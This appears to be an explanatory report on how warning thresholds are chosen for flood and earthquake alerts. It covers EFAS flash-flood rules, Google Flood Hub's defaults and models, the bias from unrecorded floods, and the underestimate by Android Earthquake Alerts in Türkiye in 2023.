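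The analysts wrote that the false alarms under the first three options "would not be acceptable to EFAS partners" and recommended keeping the rule of 30% at the 5-year level. With beta lowered to 0.7, this rule still did not have the best score, so choosing it in effect gave precision even more weight, though the analysts named no figure.

In an invented example with 150 flash floods, one option produces 50 hits, 100 misses and 150 false alarms, and another produces 30 hits, 120 misses and 70 false alarms. With beta at 0.7, they score nearly the same, 0.27 and 0.26. The second option issues 100 alerts instead of 200 but misses 20 more floods. By the cost-loss rule, it is better only if handling an alert costs more than a fifth of the loss that the alert could prevent. ECMWF's analysis did not estimate either amount.

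False alarms were also easier to see in the evidence than misses. Partners could give feedback on each notification they received, but a missed flood gave them no notification to comment on. If a small flood went unrecorded in all three sources, a correct notification about it counted as a false alarm. Both problems would make a lower threshold look worse than it was.

A lower threshold still had a drawback. ECMWF attributes many misses under all four options to local thunderstorms that the forecasts could not capture. Lowering the threshold would not help with a storm that appears in none of the forecast runs, so it would add fewer hits for each extra false alarm than it would with a more accurate forecast.

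A single threshold also affects countries differently. Most of the events recorded in 2022 came late in the year, and the largest numbers were around the Mediterranean, including Italy and the Balkans. The common rule therefore depends heavily on one season and one part of Europe. Countries where flash floods are rarer will probably get a higher share of false alarms.

The partners' complaints seem to contradict their 2006 feedback, when most preferred extra false alarms to later reports. The number of messages may explain the difference. EFAS sent 50 reports in 2005, and Sprokkereef counts 1,517 flash-flood notifications in 2025, about four a day across Europe. Flash-flood notifications also tend to be less accurate than formal notifications, and agencies have less time to check them.

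The 30% threshold was still in force in May 2026, now for catchments of 150 to 1,000 square kilometres. In the 2025 partner survey, 83% rated the added value of the flash-flood notifications as high or very high, the best result since 2017, even though partners still reported misses and false alarms. This suggests that the agencies that answered accept the rule, but it doesn't show whether people in the flooded valleys would have chosen the same balance between misses and false alarms.

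### How often the notifications prove right

EFAS asks partners whether each flood happened. Its bulletins in 2024 reported that a flood followed about 65% of formal notifications, but this was based on feedback for only 23% of them. If every notification without feedback was a false alarm, the true share would be 15%, and if every one was correct, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 65% could be too high or too low, because agencies may be more willing to reply after a real flood, or after an annoying false alarm. The figure also doesn't show what share of floods EFAS caught, because it leaves out the ones EFAS missed.

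When rivers in northern Germany flooded in December 2023 and January 2024, EFAS issued 11 formal notifications, five informal ones and one flash-flood notification. PreventionWeb's *European flood awareness system* summarises an official assessment, which judged the overall performance good but found that accuracy and lead time could improve on some rivers. The assessment also found inaccuracies in how staff applied the protocol, and recommended simpler procedures for large, complex floods. Duty officers have to apply the rule, sometimes to many rivers at once, so it is not always applied as written.

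### Who approves a change of rule

It is unclear who formally approves a new threshold. Partners can vote at their annual meeting, but Sprokkereef does not say whether this includes voting on notification rules. ECMWF's release notes for the 2024 version list the new criteria and invite feedback on the test version, but do not name the body that approved the criteria. The flash-flood analysis ends with a recommendation and does not identify who accepted it. The JRC manages EFAS and coordinates its scientific development, so it probably makes the final decision after consulting partners.

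In the Pacific, by contrast, member states agreed on the new messages by consensus, and the dates of their decisions are public. EFAS's less formal process has let it change its rules quickly, but it also makes it hard for a partner that wants fewer missed floods to know where to object, and for the public to find out who accepted the misses.

A partner that disagrees with the rule can set its own threshold. It receives the total probability for its rivers twice a day and could alert its staff at 20% instead of 50%. Someone would have to check the forecasts without waiting for an email, which is easier for a large national service than for a small regional one.

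### AI in the forecast and in the rule

On 10 September 2025, ECMWF's AI weather model, AIFS Single, replaced one of the two single weather forecasts in EFAS. Zsoter, Chevallier and colleagues report in *AI takes CEMS flood forecasting into a new era* that AIFS Single often outperforms ECMWF's conventional forecast. Its advantage is smaller for extreme events, mainly because its grid is coarser, at 28 kilometres compared with nine.

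The new AI model has the same weight as the forecast it replaced, because its own record was too short to calculate one. ECMWF plans to recalculate the weights when the record is long enough. Until then, the 50% threshold applies to a total in which the AI forecast is weighted by another model's past performance. The effect is probably small, since the ensembles have more weight than the single forecasts, but even a small change can move a river's total above or below 50%.

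The flash-flood rule will need a larger revision. Sprokkereef reports that the COSMO ensemble will soon be retired, and that developers are considering ECMWF's ensemble, LISFLOOD's river flows or radar as replacements. The 2022 analysis tested the 30% threshold only with COSMO, so it could produce a different number of misses and false alarms with a new input.

Researchers are also testing AI in place of the river model. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) trains machine-learning models on the river flows that LISFLOOD simulated for EFAS. These simulations cover rivers across Europe, but models trained on them can also learn LISFLOOD's errors. Developers usually train river models on reconstructions of past weather, but in daily use the models receive weather forecasts, which have different errors. *AIFL* (2026) therefore trains a global model first on past weather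 and then on ECMWF's forecasts. The model predicts a single flow without a probability, so a service would need to run it on many weather forecasts to apply a rule like EFAS's.

A trial at four Dutch gauges on the Rhine and the Meuse replaced the notification rule with a small neural network trained on past EFAS forecasts and measured flows. The network outperformed an imitation of the current EFAS rule for floods two to four days ahead, but four well-measured gauges with few floods are weak evidence for a rule that has to work across Europe. The network produced only a probability of a flood, so its developer still had to choose a threshold for each lead time and decide how many false alarms to accept for each flood caught.

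## How is a flood threshold set where rivers are barely measured?

The Dutch trial used data from four well-measured gauges. Many rivers have none, so nobody knows how large a once-in-five-years flow is there, or how often a flood follows a 30% forecast. A shared provider that covers such rivers has to use a default threshold. Flood Hub, Google's free flood-forecasting website, does this on a very large scale.

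### Official levels and default levels

Google began forecasting floods in 2018 in parts of India and Bangladesh. By 2021 it was sending 115 million notifications a year to 23 million people, according to the NZ Herald. The river forecasts now cover more than two billion people in 150 countries, as Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) report in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*.

Flood Hub colours each forecast point on a river by its level of danger. In India, Bangladesh and Brazil, official agencies reportedly set the warning and danger levels. Elsewhere, the levels reportedly default to the flow with a two-year return period for a warning, the five-year flow for danger, and a rarer flow for extreme danger. Google can change these defaults at any time.

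India's national river agency, the Central Water Commission, instead compares the height of the water at a gauge with a warning level, a danger level and the highest flood level on record. A flood is "severe" between the danger level and the record, and "extreme" at or above the record. Local officials can therefore relate each level to the streets and fields at that height. The commission issues over 7,000 forecasts and advance warnings a year and puts their accuracy above 90%, but that figure leaves out floods that came without a forecast.

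### What a default return period assumes

A natural river overflows its banks roughly every year or two, so a 2-year flow is a reasonable guess at the flow at which flooding starts on unprotected land. The guess fails where people have built defences or live on ground that floods more often.

Suppose two towns lie on identical rivers and the forecasts are perfect. The first town has an embankment that holds back anything smaller than a 20-year flood. The second is on low ground and floods in 80% of years. Both receive a warning whenever the river reaches its 2-year flow, which happens in about half of years.

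| Over 20 years | Years with a flood in the town | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town behind an embankment | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Settlement on low ground | 16 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The hazard threshold causes all of these errors, so a better forecast would not remove any of them. The first town would do better with a threshold at the 20-year level, and the second with one below the 2-year flow.

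Poverty also changes how much harm a flood does. Half a metre of water may ruin the carpets in a brick house but bring down one with mud walls, so a poor district can need a much lower "danger" level than a richer one nearby. *Neighborhood Deprivation Shapes Post-Flood Population Losses in Pune and Bandung* (2026) also links deprivation to population loss in flooded neighbourhoods in one Indian and one Indonesian city.

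The right threshold also depends on the planned action. In Adamawa State, Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Google's forecasts in the trigger for cash payments to 3,000 households, according to Diaz and Royz. A false alarm wastes little here, because a poor family still benefits from the money if the river stays low. Under the cost-loss rule, a payment like this can have a much lower probability threshold than an evacuation.

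### How a model trained on measured rivers forecasts unmeasured ones

Engineers adjust the settings of a traditional river model until its output matches the measured flow of one river, which they can't do for a river without measurements. Google instead trains a single model on all the measured rivers.

The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. Google Research's *Our Models* describes how it forecasts river flow in each catchment. The network first processes a year of past weather day by day, and its memory comes to represent conditions such as soaked ground or deep snow. It then processes seven days of forecast weather and produces a probability distribution for each day's flow. It also receives fixed facts about the catchment, such as slope, soil and forest cover. The current version uses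 92 of these, including population density and economic output.

The network is trained on data from about 16,000 gauges, covering 1980 to 2023. It learns, for example, how quickly steep, rocky catchments respond to heavy rain. It can then make forecasts for an unmeasured river with similar features, because global datasets supply weather and catchment data for almost anywhere.

#### The 2024 test

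To test whether this works, researchers have to treat measured rivers as if they were unmeasured. Google trained the first global version of its model on data from 5,680 gauges. In the evaluation published in 2024, the team split the gauges at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The test also used years left out of training.

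The team compared the results with those of GloFAS, the worldwide counterpart of EFAS, for floods with return periods of one, two, five and ten years. Google's model did better on average on every continent. Its forecasts five days ahead were at least as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, and it predicted 5-year floods about as well as GloFAS predicted 1-year floods.

#### Results since then

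Version 2 of the model has nearly three times as many training gauges, a new network design and an extra weather input from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. In *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) tested it on more than 1,200 river basins using the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow.

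The median score for same-day flow was 0.83 on rivers whose earlier flows were in the training data. Leaving a river out of training lowered the score by a median of 0.12. The gap remained in forecasts seven days ahead.

| Median score, seven days ahead | River in the training data | River left out |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 without GraphCast | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Version 2 with GraphCast | 0.64 | 0.48 |

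The extra gauges and the new design improved forecasts for measured rivers but not for unmeasured ones, where both versions scored 0.37. One possible reason is that many of the new gauges come from national collections in places such as Denmark, Switzerland, Spain and Chile, which add little information about rivers in countries without gauges. The two scores are not strictly comparable, however, because version 1 was tested by excluding each of ten groups of rivers in turn, and version 2 by excluding a single set.

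On measured rivers, version 2's forecasts six days ahead were statistically no worse than version 1's same-day estimates, but on unmeasured rivers the gain in warning time was one day. The countries that most need an outside forecast have therefore gained least from the upgrade, although GraphCast did help them. The researchers all work for Google, but they have published the code and the model's output, so others can repeat the analysis.

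These scores give little direct evidence of how well alarms work, because they cover every day of the year and most days are ordinary. The model also predicts a daily average, which can stay below the danger level while a small river floods for three hours. Its skill is lowest in dry catchments, where rivers rise suddenly and the forecast depends almost entirely on accurate rainfall data.

#### The probability threshold behind the line on the screen

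The forecast line in Flood Hub is the median of the predicted distribution, the flow that the river is as likely to exceed as not. If the model gives a 40% chance of exceeding the danger level, the line stays below that level. Anyone who waits for the line to cross it is using a probability threshold of 50%, which suits a user whose cost-loss ratio is 0.5. The full distribution would support any threshold, but the line shows only the median. Cohen and colleagues evaluated the mean instead, which is usually higher than the median because river flows have a long upper tail, so their scores describe a slightly different forecast from the one Flood Hub shows.

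Google also decides which points to show. Its developer guide's *Method* page on river status explains that a search returns only "quality verified" points unless the user asks for the rest, which Google advises using with caution. Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub*, a guide for investigators, describes the same default on the website and shows the extra points that appear along Angola's Cuanza river when a user switches them on. For users who keep the default, hiding a point has the same effect as setting a probability threshold that no forecast can reach. It prevents false alarms from weak forecasts, but those users get no warning of any flood at that point.

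### Why a short record gives an unreliable threshold

A national authority could replace Google's default with a return-period threshold calculated from its own gauge, but it would need a long record. A 20-year flood has a 5% chance of happening in any year, so the chance that a 10-year record contains none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the authority uses the highest flow in that record as its extreme level, there is about a 60% chance that the level will be too low. A record must be 59 years long to have a 95% chance of including a 20-year flood.

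The threshold can also be set too high, which is less common but can be worse. There is a 10% chance that the ten years include a 100-year flood. An authority that takes that flow as its extreme level will almost never issue the highest alert.

Hydrologists reduce the problem by fitting a curve to the highest flow of each year and using it to estimate rare floods. In an invented example, a river's yearly peaks average 1,000 cubic metres per second, with a standard deviation of 400, and follow a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly maximums. The river's true 20-year flow is about 1,750. The table gives the range that would contain roughly two-thirds of the estimates of that flow.

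| Length of record | Estimated "20-year" flow (m³/s) | True return period of that flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,410 to 2,080 | 7 to 57 years |
| 40 years | 1,580 to 1,910 | 12 to 34 years |

With ten years of data, one country's "20-year" alert could by chance go out about eight times as often as another's, even if both applied the same rule to identical rivers. This would look like a difference in policy.

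India's third mark, the highest flood on record, has a similar problem at new stations. If the mark comes only from the gauge's own record, the chance that next year brings a new highest flood is 1 in 11 after ten years of records and 1 in 51 after fifty. "Extreme" floods would then be more than four times as common at the newer gauge, even if the rivers behave the same way.

### Flash floods learned from the news

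Gauges don't help much with flash floods, which often start far from any river. In March 2026 Google added a separate model for cities, trained on news reports.

The team used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to pick out articles about floods and extract where and when each flood happened. *Disaster risk knowledge*, from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes how the method then matches place names, down to neighbourhoods and streets, to areas on a map. The resulting dataset, Groundsource, contains 2.6 million flood records from more than 150 countries, according to Google Research's *Introducing Groundsource*, and goes back to 2000. The team built it because existing records were too sparse, too imprecise or limited to certain regions, as Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Groundsource*.

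The labels are rough. ITU reports that 60% of records in a manual check had the right place and time. Another 22% were close enough to use, for example naming the right district or a date within a day of the flood's peak. The dataset included 85% to 100% of the severe floods that established monitoring systems recorded from 2020 to 2026, so its main weakness is probably with smaller floods.

The flash-flood model uses the past week's weather, a forecast for the next day and facts about the area to estimate the probability of a flash flood within 24 hours in each 20-by-20-kilometre square. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* says it covers only squares with more than about 40,000 people, or 100 per square kilometre. The model gives no forecast for villages in less populated areas, partly because journalists report fewer floods there.

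#### Precision and recall

Zlydenko and Cohen measured precision against Groundsource and recall against GDACS, the disaster alert system of the UN and the EU. The two figures refer to different sets of floods, because a reported flood of any size can make an alert correct, but only high-impact events count toward recall.

They published the results by country as maps, with few numbers. They report that the model does as well in much of South America and South-East Asia as in the richest countries. They estimated that the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings had 22% recall and 44% precision by the same measures. The comparison is harsh on the American service, because its warnings had to be converted to Google's squares and 24-hour periods, though forecasters issue them for much smaller areas and shorter times.

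The maps' colour scale stops at 50%, so a country with 50% precision looks the same as one with 80%. Countries with fewer than ten recorded floods are missing because their scores would be mostly noise. Zlydenko and Cohen say that many African countries lack enough independent records to estimate the model's accuracy well. Nobody can check a threshold properly in those countries, even though the model may issue alerts there.

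#### The missing cut-off

Google's *Method* page for developers lists two grades of flash-flood alert, for areas "likely" and "highly likely" to be affected, but gives no probability for either. A national authority with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 can't tell whether "likely" starts at 10%, 30% or 60%. In ordinary English the word suggests more than half, but if measured precision is below 50%, no flood was recorded after most alerts. An authority could estimate the cut-off by counting how often a flood follows each grade of alert, if someone records the floods.

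### What happens when half the floods go unrecorded

Suppose the model sends 100 alerts in a country and a real flood follows 60 of them. If news reports or official records cover only half of the country's floods, about 30 of the 60 will be on record. The other 30 will look like false alarms, and measured precision will be 30% instead of 60%. In general, if recording doesn't depend on whether there was an alert,

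measured precision = true precision × share of floods recorded

A developer who sees 30% may raise the probability threshold to reduce the apparent false alarms. In the next example, two countries each have 80 floods and equally good forecasts, but country X records all its floods and country Y records half.

| Probability threshold | Alerts | Alerts followed by a flood | Floods missed | Measured precision in X | Measured precision in Y |
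|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| Higher | 40 | 32 | 48 | 80% | 40% |

If the developer requires at least 40% measured precision everywhere, X keeps the lower threshold and Y gets the higher one. Y then misses 48 floods instead of 20, only because of its poor records. Y could meet a 50% requirement only if every alert were correct.

Missing records can also distort the model. If half of a country's floods are missing from the training data, the model treats those days as flood-free and may predict a 20% chance of flooding when the true chance is 40%. With a common threshold of 30%, that country would receive no alert, while a country with complete records would receive one at the same risk. The model could learn this pattern from local characteristics associated with sparse news coverage, such as population or wealth. It is unknown how much this happens in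 Google's model.

Recall is less sensitive to missing records. In the example, the lower threshold catches 60 of the 80 floods, or 75%. If Y records half of the caught floods and half of the missed ones, it will count 30 hits out of 40 floods, which is also 75%. But real records are more likely to include large floods in big cities, which may be easier to forecast, so measured recall is probably too high where records are sparse.

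Older flood archives have this problem too. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) notes that the Dartmouth Flood Observatory, whose archive many researchers use, relies on news and government sources, that the information about a flood does not always match its size, and that news coverage varies in intensity between nations.

Google knows that its precision figures are too low. Its team checked 100 random alerts on each continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods. This check can correct a continent's average, but a sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. In Africa, which has 54 countries, it also provides an average of fewer than two alerts per country. Nor can it identify floods that left no evidence. A national authority could do better by phoning local officials after a random sample of alerts, which would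 cost little and directly estimate the share of real floods that get recorded.

Better flood records would help. Researchers designed the *HazMiner dataset* to improve records in the Global South, using language models to search 6.4 million news articles in 58 languages. It lists 3,606 flash floods between 2017 and 2024. Searching more languages will add more floods to the dataset, but not those that no journalist covered.

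### Where AI weather forecasts are weaker

An AI weather model can be more accurate on average and still make a flood threshold less reliable. For example, Cohen and colleagues found that GraphCast improved the timing of the river forecasts but reduced their variation, so the forecasts underestimated high flows, particularly several days ahead.

Most AI weather models understate the extremes that an alarm threshold is meant to detect, because developers train them to minimise the average squared error. If a storm is equally likely to drop 100 millimetres of rain on a valley or to miss it completely, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 50 millimetres, an amount that will not fall in either case. Such forecasts still score well over many days.

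A forecast that underestimates a flood can stop an alert from going out. The invented river has an average yearly peak of 1,000 cubic metres per second and a 5-year flow of about 1,290, so a storm on course to produce a flow of 1,350 would trigger an alert. If the forecast shrinks the difference from the average by a fifth, it predicts 1,280 and no alert goes out. Record-breaking floods should be the hardest to forecast, since the training data contain no example of that size in that place, and countries with short records and few gauges contribute the fewest examples of any kind.

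AI weather forecasts also improve predictions more for measured rivers than for unmeasured ones. Adding GraphCast raised the seven-day score by 0.14 on measured rivers and by 0.11 on unmeasured ones, which widened the gap between them. The river forecasts are least accurate in dry regions, many of which also have few gauges.

Evaluations can miss these differences if they include only well-measured places. *AIFL*, the global river model trained on ECMWF's forecasts, reached a median correlation of 0.81 with measured flows one day ahead, but the test covered only gauges that were in its training data. This result is useful evidence for a country with gauges, but it doesn't show how well the model would work on ungauged rivers.

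### Using a simulated past

Where river records are short, a provider can calculate return periods from its model's simulated past flows, as EFAS does. The US National Weather Service does the same for its National Water Model. Google has published simulated flows for over a million locations, which gives almost any country a multi-decade simulated record for unmeasured rivers.

In the Gumbel example, a 40-year simulation would narrow the range for the true return period of a "20-year" level from 7–57 years to 12–34 years. This is the best case, because it ignores errors in the simulation. As with EFAS, those errors cancel out only if they stay constant. A new dam can change the errors in Google's model for that river, because the model uses a fixed description of each catchment.

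Flattened forecasts create another mismatch. The simulated past uses weather reconstructions with realistic extremes, while a forecast for next week may use GraphCast, which smooths extremes. The provider can correct this by computing a separate threshold for each number of days ahead from forecasts re-run for past dates. Google's published archive includes such re-runs. In the example, a 5-year level computed from equally flattened forecasts would be about 1,230, so the predicted 1,280 would trigger the alert.

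Even a perfect simulation of a river would not show how high the flow must be to flood a particular street, but residents often know which past floods reached their homes. A flood officer could ask them, look up the simulated flow on those dates, and set the local danger level just below the lowest of those flows. This takes a few days of interviews per town and needs no gauge.

### Borrowing records from similar rivers

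Ten rivers with ten years of measurements each provide 100 years of data. If their floods were independent, the chance that the combined record contained no 20-year flood would be 0.6%, compared with 60% for a single river. Hydrologists therefore divide each river's yearly peaks by that river's average peak, combine the results into one curve for the group, and multiply the curve by an estimate of the unmeasured river's average peak.

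But neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storm. If all ten always flooded together, the combined record would contain no more information than ten years of data. Choosing rivers further apart makes their floods more independent but less similar. Errors in the estimated average for the unmeasured river also affect every level on the curve.

Google's model also pools data across rivers, and it learns from the data which rivers are similar. The 0.12 loss on rivers left out of training is a rough measure of what data from other rivers cannot replace.

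### Recalibrating with local records

A country that accepts an outside forecast can still adjust the alarm threshold using its own records. Foo and Chang (2026) describe one way to do this in *Small-Area Precipitation Forecasting and Drought-Flood Early Warning*. Their AI rainfall model keeps a running score of how unusual the weather has become and issues an alarm when the score passes a limit. They run the system on local weather from ordinary periods and adjust the limit until false alarms are as rare as intended, such as once in 1,000 observations.

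Setting the threshold by a chosen false-alarm rate suits places with few recorded floods, because it needs only records of quiet weather. It also lets officials discuss the value choice in terms of how often false alarms would occur. With hourly data, one false alarm in 1,000 observations means one about every six weeks, and one in 10,000 means one about every 14 months. But the false-alarm rate alone doesn't show how many floods the system will miss.

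In tests on data from Taiwan, the Horn of Africa and Texas, the method cut the false alarm ratio by a factor of three to five compared with simple limits on rainfall or a drought index, and it detected as many events. During Typhoon Haikui in 2023, it signalled flash-flood risk three to four hours before Taiwan's official alert. Taiwan has about 500 automatic rain gauges, one of the densest networks in the world. In the Horn of Africa, the outside check covered droughts, so the result does not show that the method would work for floods there.

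Recalibrating the probabilities themselves takes far more data. An authority needs about 246 forecasts that give a 20% chance of flooding to check, to within five percentage points, whether floods follow 20% of them. If a river gets six such forecasts a year, collecting that many would take 41 years. Pooling forecasts from twenty such rivers would take about two years, but a correction that suits the group may be wrong for any one river.

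### Retraining an open model

Agencies can also change the model. Google has released the code for both versions of its river model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. According to Nearing and Cohen in *The next chapter in flood resilience*, a national service can add its own gauge records and retrain the model without giving Google the data. Many governments treat river data as sensitive, so keeping the data in-house removes one obstacle.

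The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tested the system and found its forecasts comparable in quality to those of traditional models tuned to local rivers. The institute wrote software that connects the model to Delft-FEWS, a platform that many flood services already use. Running the model in real time also required a paid licence for ECMWF's forecasts, but the free data that ECMWF now offers to national services may reduce that cost.

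The Czech result is encouraging for countries with good records, but a service with three working gauges has little to add to a set of 16,000 gauges and may have no one who can train a neural network. It may benefit more from running the model itself, which would give it the whole probability distribution and let it set its own threshold instead of reading the median line on Google's website.

### Adding new stations

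A new gauge takes decades to show how often rare floods occur, but within a few seasons it shows whether the model's flow estimates for that river are too high or too low, and it links those estimates to the water level in the town. It also lets the authority count hits, misses and false alarms, which it can't do from simulations.

A new gauge takes longer to improve Google's forecasts. Google Research states that its models generally do not use real-time government data, so the gauge helps only after its measurements reach the public archives and Google retrains the model, or after the national service retrains the open version. In 2021 WMO's members committed to free exchange of Earth system data, but someone must also repair the gauge after each flood and publish its readings. A donor that pays for the instrument but not its upkeep may leave the country with another record too short to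 set a threshold.

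## Who decides when a phone alarm must sound within seconds?

Officials can have days to discuss whether to warn people about a forecast flood, but only seconds for an earthquake. On 23 April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, and Google's alert reached phones in Istanbul, 75 kilometres away, about five seconds before the shaking. If an official had taken six seconds to approve the alert, it would have arrived after the shaking began. Whoever writes the alert rule beforehand therefore makes the decision, and for Android phones in 98 countries that is Google.

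### From phone sensor to alarm

Almost every smartphone contains an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when someone turns the phone. When the phone is plugged in and lying still, this sensor can also detect an earthquake. Android Earthquake Alerts tries to detect the earthquake's fast P-wave, which does little harm, and warn people before the slower S-wave arrives and does most of the damage.

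*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system identifies an earthquake. When a phone detects a sudden change in motion, it sends the recording and a rough location to Google's servers. A single phone is weak evidence, because someone may have bumped the table, so the servers check whether the pattern of triggered phones fits an earthquake. If it does, they estimate its position, depth and magnitude. In an April 2025 earthquake, 560 phones within 30 kilometres of the epicentre picked up the shaking, while the Turkish network had only two stations that close.

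Magnitude measures an earthquake's overall size, but the danger to a person depends on the shaking where they are. The Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale rates that shaking from 1 to 12. At MMI 3 a few people notice a weak tremor, at MMI 5 nearly everyone feels it, and at MMI 8 it is severe. The system calculates how far from the epicentre each level of shaking should reach and alerts the phones inside that distance. Google's *Android early earthquake warnings* lists three alerts, all of which require a magnitude of at least 4.5.

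| Alert | Predicted shaking | What the phone does |
|---|---|---|
| BeAware | MMI 3 or 4 | Shows an ordinary notification and respects silent settings |
| BeReady | MMI 4 in a "significant earthquake" | May override Do Not Disturb |
| TakeAction | MMI 5 or more | Fills the screen, plays a loud sound and overrides Do Not Disturb |

A fault takes time to break, so the first estimate of a large earthquake's magnitude is often too low. The system widens the alert as the estimate rises. Mousavi and colleagues published this sequence for April 2025, when only BeAware and TakeAction alerts were in use.

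| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Reach of BeAware | Reach of TakeAction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.83 | 70 km | None |
| 8.9 | 5.03 | 92 km | 10 km |
| 12.7 | 5.82 | 329 km | 28 km |
| 17.1 | 6.04 | 365 km | 29 km |

If the system had waited for a better estimate, people near the epicentre would have lost their warning. Stogaitis (2025), an engineer on the project, reports in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years.

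### Which parts of the rule are public

Google has published its hazard thresholds, the magnitude floor and the MMI levels, and has also changed them. An earlier version of its page listed only BeAware and TakeAction. The current page does not define the "significant earthquake" that triggers BeReady, so an outsider cannot tell when a phone will sound at MMI 4.

The probability thresholds are harder to find. The system needs a minimum confidence that an earthquake is happening, which Mousavi and colleagues describe only as "sufficiently high". It also needs a rule for places that may or may not reach MMI 5. It calculates the TakeAction area from one magnitude estimate and a formula that relates magnitude to shaking. If the formula gives the typical shaking at each distance, a person at the edge of the area has roughly a 50% chance of experiencing MMI 5. That implied threshold is high for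 an action as easy as getting under a table.

Google keeps the phone records and survey answers private, citing user privacy. TechSpot reports that Google's algorithms are also proprietary, and that Allen Husker, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, thinks independent access to the data and algorithms would build confidence in the system.

Governments outside the United States seem to have had little say. Google launched its earthquake alerts in California in 2020 with the US Geological Survey and the governor's emergency office. *Introducing Android Earthquake Alerts outside the U.S.* (Spooner, 2021) announced automatic alerts in Greece and New Zealand and told users how to turn them off, but mentioned no role for either government. *Android Earthquake Alerts now available across the U.S.* (Spooner, 2024) names a seismologist, an academic researcher and a disaster-preparedness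 centre among the experts Google consulted.

The published alert levels are the same everywhere, though Google may have talked to governments privately. When the system reached the Philippines, Rappler reported the same MMI levels. Countries might prefer different thresholds for the loud alert, such as MMI 4 where many brick houses are weak or MMI 6 where building codes are strict. Individuals can switch the alerts off, but Google describes no way for a national authority to change the threshold.

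### The failure in Türkiye

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, and a second large one followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's system was running but estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9. It sent TakeAction alerts to 469 phones and BeAware alerts to about half a million. About ten million people within 98 miles (158 kilometres) of the epicentre could have received TakeAction alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Most were probably asleep, and BeAware alerts do not wake people whose phones are on Do Not Disturb.

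The system did slightly better with the second earthquake, sending 8,158 TakeAction alerts and almost four million BeAware alerts.

The main fault was in the magnitude estimate. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases over 20,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.9 earthquake, which produces MMI 5 shaking over a small area at most. A lower hazard threshold would have helped little. Even if Google had sent the loud alert to every phone that received either kind, it would have reached about half a million phones, 5% of the ten million.

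Results from other systems suggest that a better estimate was possible. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) reports that Earthquake Network, a separate phone-based system that people join by installing an app, gave some users up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking in the same earthquake.

*Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed seismometer records from both earthquakes through EPIC, an algorithm used by ShakeAlert, the public warning system on the US West Coast. EPIC also underestimated both magnitudes, but its early estimates were around 7. With an alert threshold of MMI 3 or 4, the simulated alerts covered large areas and gave up to 20 to 30 seconds of warning where shaking reached MMI 6 to 8. A low threshold can make up for a moderate underestimate, but not for one of three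 magnitude units.

Google's researchers changed their algorithm and ran the new version on data from the first earthquake. It produced ten million TakeAction alerts and 67 million BeAware alerts. This shows that the phones had recorded enough information, but it is a weak test of the new algorithm compared with later earthquakes, because the researchers already knew what this earthquake looked like.

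### Two years without the details

In 2023 Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well", although BBC reporters had spent months looking in the affected towns and cities and found nobody who had received TakeAction before the first earthquake. Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025) reprints another statement from 2023. In it, Google said that the system had detected both earthquakes and that people may miss an alert because of poor internet access or because it comes at night, but did not mention the magnitude error.

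Google researchers and Richard Allen, a Berkeley seismologist who also works with the company, published the details in *Science* in July 2025. Elizabeth Reddy, who teaches at the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC she was "really frustrated" that it had taken so long.

Google's delay in disclosing how badly the system had underestimated a major earthquake affected other countries too. The system was active in 98 countries by the end of 2023, so people in all of them were relying on it before the disclosure. A national authority that knew about the error could have warned its public that a silent phone did not mean they were safe. The BBC also asked Google how the system performed in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake and had received no answer when it published its report.

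### What 90% and 99% measure

The April 2025 earthquake near Istanbul was a better test for Google. Mousavi and colleagues report a true positive rate of 90% and a precision of 99%. They divided the region into squares roughly 20 kilometres across and counted the residents of each.

The true positive rate is the share of people living where shaking reached at least MMI 3 whose squares were covered by an alert before the S-wave arrived. It was 90%, or about 36 million people, with a median warning of 56 seconds. About 9% lived in squares that received no alert. Precision was 99%, so only about 1% of the people in alerted squares were outside the shaken area.

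Both figures are for BeAware, the quiet alert. They also count all residents, including those without a working Android phone, but the system alerted about 16 million users. The researchers decided where people had felt shaking partly from the answers of people who had searched Google for information about the earthquake. Such people are more likely than their neighbours to have felt it, so the estimated shaken area may be too large and the precision too high.

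TakeAction performed far worse. About eight million people lived where shaking reached MMI 5, but only about 117,000 of them, roughly 1%, were in squares that TakeAction covered. The alert came 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking.

Mousavi and colleagues blame the magnitude estimate, which peaked at 6.04, only about 0.2 too low. But the alert extended less than half the distance from the epicentre to Istanbul, where shaking reached MMI 5. The formula that converts magnitude into shaking probably contributed too, since soft ground strengthened the shaking in some places.

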